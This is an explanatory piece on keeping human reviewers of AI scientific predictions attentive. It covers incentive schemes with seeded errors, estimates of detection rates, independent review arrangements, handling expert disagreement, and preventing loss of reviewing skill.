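Checking takes effort, and as an AI system improves, that effort makes less difference to how accurate the reviewer appears. Suppose a laboratory pays a reviewer $1 for each correct verdict, and the AI is wrong 1% of the time. A reviewer who approves 1,000 predictions without reading them earns $990. One who reads them all and catches every error earns $1,000, which is $10 more.

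Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse this problem mathematically. In the simplest version of their model, a reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of catching an error. The cost of effort grows with its square. Suppose that full effort on one prediction costs the reviewer the equivalent of $5, so effort *e* costs $5*e*². If the AI errs with probability *p* and the laboratory pays *R* for each correct verdict, the reviewer's expected gain is

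*R*(1 − *p*(1 − *e*)) − 5*e*².

This is highest when *Rp* = 10*e*, so the laboratory has to pay *R* = 10*e* / *p*. For a detection rate of 80%, it has to pay $8 / *p*, or $800 if the AI is wrong on 1% of predictions.

Yin and colleagues prove that under any linear scheme, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Paying only for verdicts that someone later spot-checks doesn't help, because the AI is right about nearly all of those as well. More elaborate schemes might add a bonus for high overall accuracy or for agreeing with other reviewers, but if pay depends only on accuracy, it still has to rise without limit as *p* approaches zero. The proven minimum for these schemes rises more slowly. For a reviewer who values each extra dollar equally, it grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, which only triples when *p* falls from 10% to 0.1%, while 1/*p*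 grows a hundredfold.

### A bonus for catching seeded errors

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant known errors among the predictions and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer catches. The reviewer knows how often this happens but not where. In the simple model, effort is then

*e* = seeding rate × value of the bonus to the reviewer,

measured in units where full effort costs one half. The AI's own error rate doesn't appear in the formula. In the dollar example, the unit is $10, so seeding 5% of the predictions and paying $160 for each seeded error caught gives an effort of 0.05 × 16, or 0.8. The average bonus per prediction is 0.05 × 0.8 × $160 = $6.40.

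| AI error rate | Pay per correct verdict needed for 80% detection | Average bonus per prediction with seeding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80 | $6.40 |
| 1% | $800 | $6.40 |
| 0.1% | $8,000 | $6.40 |

The bonus must not reward reviewers for rejecting everything. In Yin and colleagues' scheme, reviewers earn it only by giving the correct answer, but the experiment with emissions figures suggests that having to do this can discourage people from rejecting errors. A laboratory could instead ask reviewers to point out exactly what is wrong and have someone else correct it. It should also track how many correct predictions each reviewer rejects.

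The model assumes that reviewers weigh only their pay against their effort. This fits online workers better than scientists, many of whom review without pay and would be embarrassed to approve a false result. Pay in the model also can't fall below zero, which leaves out losses such as a damaged reputation. A chemist about to spend a year on a compound has a strong reason to check the prediction even without a bonus.

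But even a conscientious scientist has limited time. After reading 200 correct predictions in a row, they may reasonably decide to spend the next hour on their own experiment instead. In that sense the model applies to them too, and seeded errors give them a reason to keep looking. A cash bonus probably wouldn't add much. The £0.75 bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no effect, perhaps because it was small, or because the workers were already trying and couldn't catch the hard errors. Yin and colleagues estimate that their method could reduce the cost of collecting data by 70% to 80%, but they base this on simulations in which the reviewers behave as the model assumes.

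A laboratory could begin by adding known errors to a batch of predictions, without offering a bonus for catching them, and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Someone outside the review has to keep a list of the added errors and remove them all before anyone uses the batch.

### Measuring the detection rate

Seeded errors are also useful for estimating how many real errors the experts have missed. Suppose a laboratory plants 50 errors in a batch, and its experts catch 35 of them and 14 real ones. Their detection rate on the seeded errors is 35 / 50, or 70%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the batch contained about

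14 / 0.70 = 20 real errors,

and six are still there. With only 50 seeded errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, which would put the number of real errors between about 17 and 25. Luck in how many real errors the experts happened to find widens the range further.

The estimate will be too low if the real errors are harder to spot than the seeded ones. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of swapped digits and 31% of misapplied rules. If the laboratory had seeded only swapped digits, it would estimate 17 real errors from the 14 found. If the real errors were misapplied rules, there would be about 45.

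Tests of AI reviewers have the same difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying subtlety in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and almost every system caught more of the blatant ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information. It is unknown how closely these planted errors resemble real ones.

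Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of seeded errors. A laboratory can alter correct AI output, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce unnatural mistakes, or it can reuse real AI errors that people caught earlier. The reused errors look natural but are probably easier to catch than errors nobody has found. A good set should therefore include conceptual errors and missing information, and the laboratory should calculate a separate detection rate for each kind.

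A laboratory can use the same seeded errors to test whether a second reviewer is worth having. Suppose two experts check the batch separately and each catches 35 of the 50. If they miss errors independently, both will miss about 0.30 × 0.30 × 50 = 4.5 of them, and the pair's detection rate is 91%. If both miss the same 12, the pair catches only 38, or 76%. The second expert then adds only three detections, and the laboratory should replace one of the two with someone from another field or use a different kind of check.

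### How to arrange the reviews

Having experts record their own answer before they see the AI's can make their judgment more independent. O'Brien and colleagues cite experimental evidence that engaging with a task first reduces overreliance, though it takes more effort. But in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made their own identifications first, and some still switched to a wrong answer when an AI system recommended it. The method suits short tasks, such as classifying an image. An expert can't write their own version of a 50-page proof before reading it, but they can note in advance which steps are likely to be hard and what result would surprise them.

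The case for hiding the AI's confidence is weaker. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested nearly the opposite, showing some of its 72 physicians the AI's accuracy on a standard test and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. The trial can't separate the effects of the two kinds of information. It also doesn't show that the AI's own confidence would help, because the ratings came from other models. If all the models shared a mistake, a high rating could make that mistake more convincing.

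A third option is for the AI to give no answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias among clinicians but increased false negatives. A sensible compromise is to hide the AI's confidence and explanation until the expert records a first verdict, then reveal them and let the expert revise the verdict. The laboratory should keep both verdicts, because the changes show how much the AI influences the experts and whether it improves their answers.

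Two reviewers should work apart, without seeing each other's verdicts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI. Even reviewers who work apart aren't fully independent if both start from the AI's answer, which Beck and colleagues warn can inflate agreement. At least one should therefore start from the data. It may also help to include someone sceptical of AI.

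Having experts read an analysis separately isn't always enough. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analysed the same data and reached opposite conclusions. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics examined 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, and found analyses without major errors on both sides of every question. The agents had made different but defensible choices. A second expert who only reads one of these analyses is unlikely to notice that its conclusion depends on such choices, but might get a different answer by analysing the data independently.

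Little evidence supports any particular daily limit on reviewing. Attention declines with fatigue and heavy caseloads, according to Sánchez, but the decline will depend on the work. The emissions task was too short to show a decline. A laboratory can find its own limit by spreading seeded errors through the day. About 40 seeded errors in each period would usually be enough to reveal a drop in the detection rate from 80% in the morning to 50% in the late afternoon.

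Any limit means some output will go unchecked. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, let groups of AI agents do research for several weeks and estimated that a full review of the results would take months. A laboratory with such a backlog should label the unread results as unchecked rather than ask experts to read faster, which would produce more approvals without making the results much safer.

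Written reasons make a check easier for others to examine, but there is little evidence that they make reviewers more attentive. Sánchez cites a medical ethicist's recommendation that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, giving a reason other than that it came from the AI. The emissions experiment suggests that reviewers may reject less often if only rejections require an explanation, so the form should ask for about the same amount of writing whether they accept or reject. It should also ask what the reviewer did, such as which calculation they repeated, instead of how confident they feel.

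Specific questions seem to help reviewers more than general training does. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback had no effect on review quality, although the results varied widely. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that junior researchers taught to use a structured checking tool detected poor reporting of clinical trials more accurately than journals' usual process did. Checklists are best at finding missing information, which is what the AI systems in Litvak's test overlooked.

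### When experts disagree

Disagreement between experts often reveals a difficult or ambiguous case, so a laboratory shouldn't settle it by majority vote. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 31% chance of catching a certain kind of error, as in the emissions experiment, and they miss errors independently. A majority will catch the error only 23% of the time, less often than one reviewer alone. If a single objection is enough to trigger a closer look, they will catch it 67% of the time. This rule also produces more false alarms, but an unnecessary second look usually does much less harm than a missed error.

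The closer look should begin with why the experts disagree. One may have noticed something the other overlooked, and pointing it out may settle the matter. Or they may be applying different standards, as in the dispute over whether a disordered crystal counts as the predicted material. More measurements won't resolve that, so the laboratory has to decide which standard suits the intended use and record the decision.

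Very little disagreement between reviewers can also be a warning sign. If 100 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, and two reviewers each catch 70% of the errors independently, they should disagree about 42 predictions even if neither ever rejects a correct one. If they disagree about only five, they may have conferred, or they may both be approving nearly everything. They may also both be catching nearly all the errors, and seeded errors can help distinguish these possibilities.

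### Keeping the skill to check

A scientist who only reviews AI output may gradually lose the ability to review it well, because much of an experienced reviewer's suspicion comes from having produced bad results personally. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that most AI systems for scientific research leave people to set goals and verify the results. They warn that relying on such systems could erode scientists' skills, especially those of junior researchers, and cite a study in which dependence on AI coding assistants reduced people's understanding of the underlying concepts.

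The most direct evidence comes from medicine. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the change and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some or all of the fall. It also can't show whether the effect lasts or whether anything similar happens to scientists.

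The possible harm is serious enough to justify having reviewers regularly do some of the work without AI, which takes little extra effort. Random audits are a good time to do this. If experts label the audit sample before they see the AI's answers, they get practice and the laboratory gets labels that the AI hasn't influenced. Comparing their results from year to year, on material of similar difficulty, would show whether their unaided skill is declining.

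Junior scientists need more than audits because they haven't yet learned the skills that audits help maintain. A doctoral student who will later check predicted crystal structures should first fit some diffraction patterns by hand, including a few where the obvious structure is wrong. This is slower than letting the AI do it, so a supervisor under pressure to publish may be tempted to skip it. The harm would appear only years later, when the laboratory needs someone who can tell that the AI is wrong.
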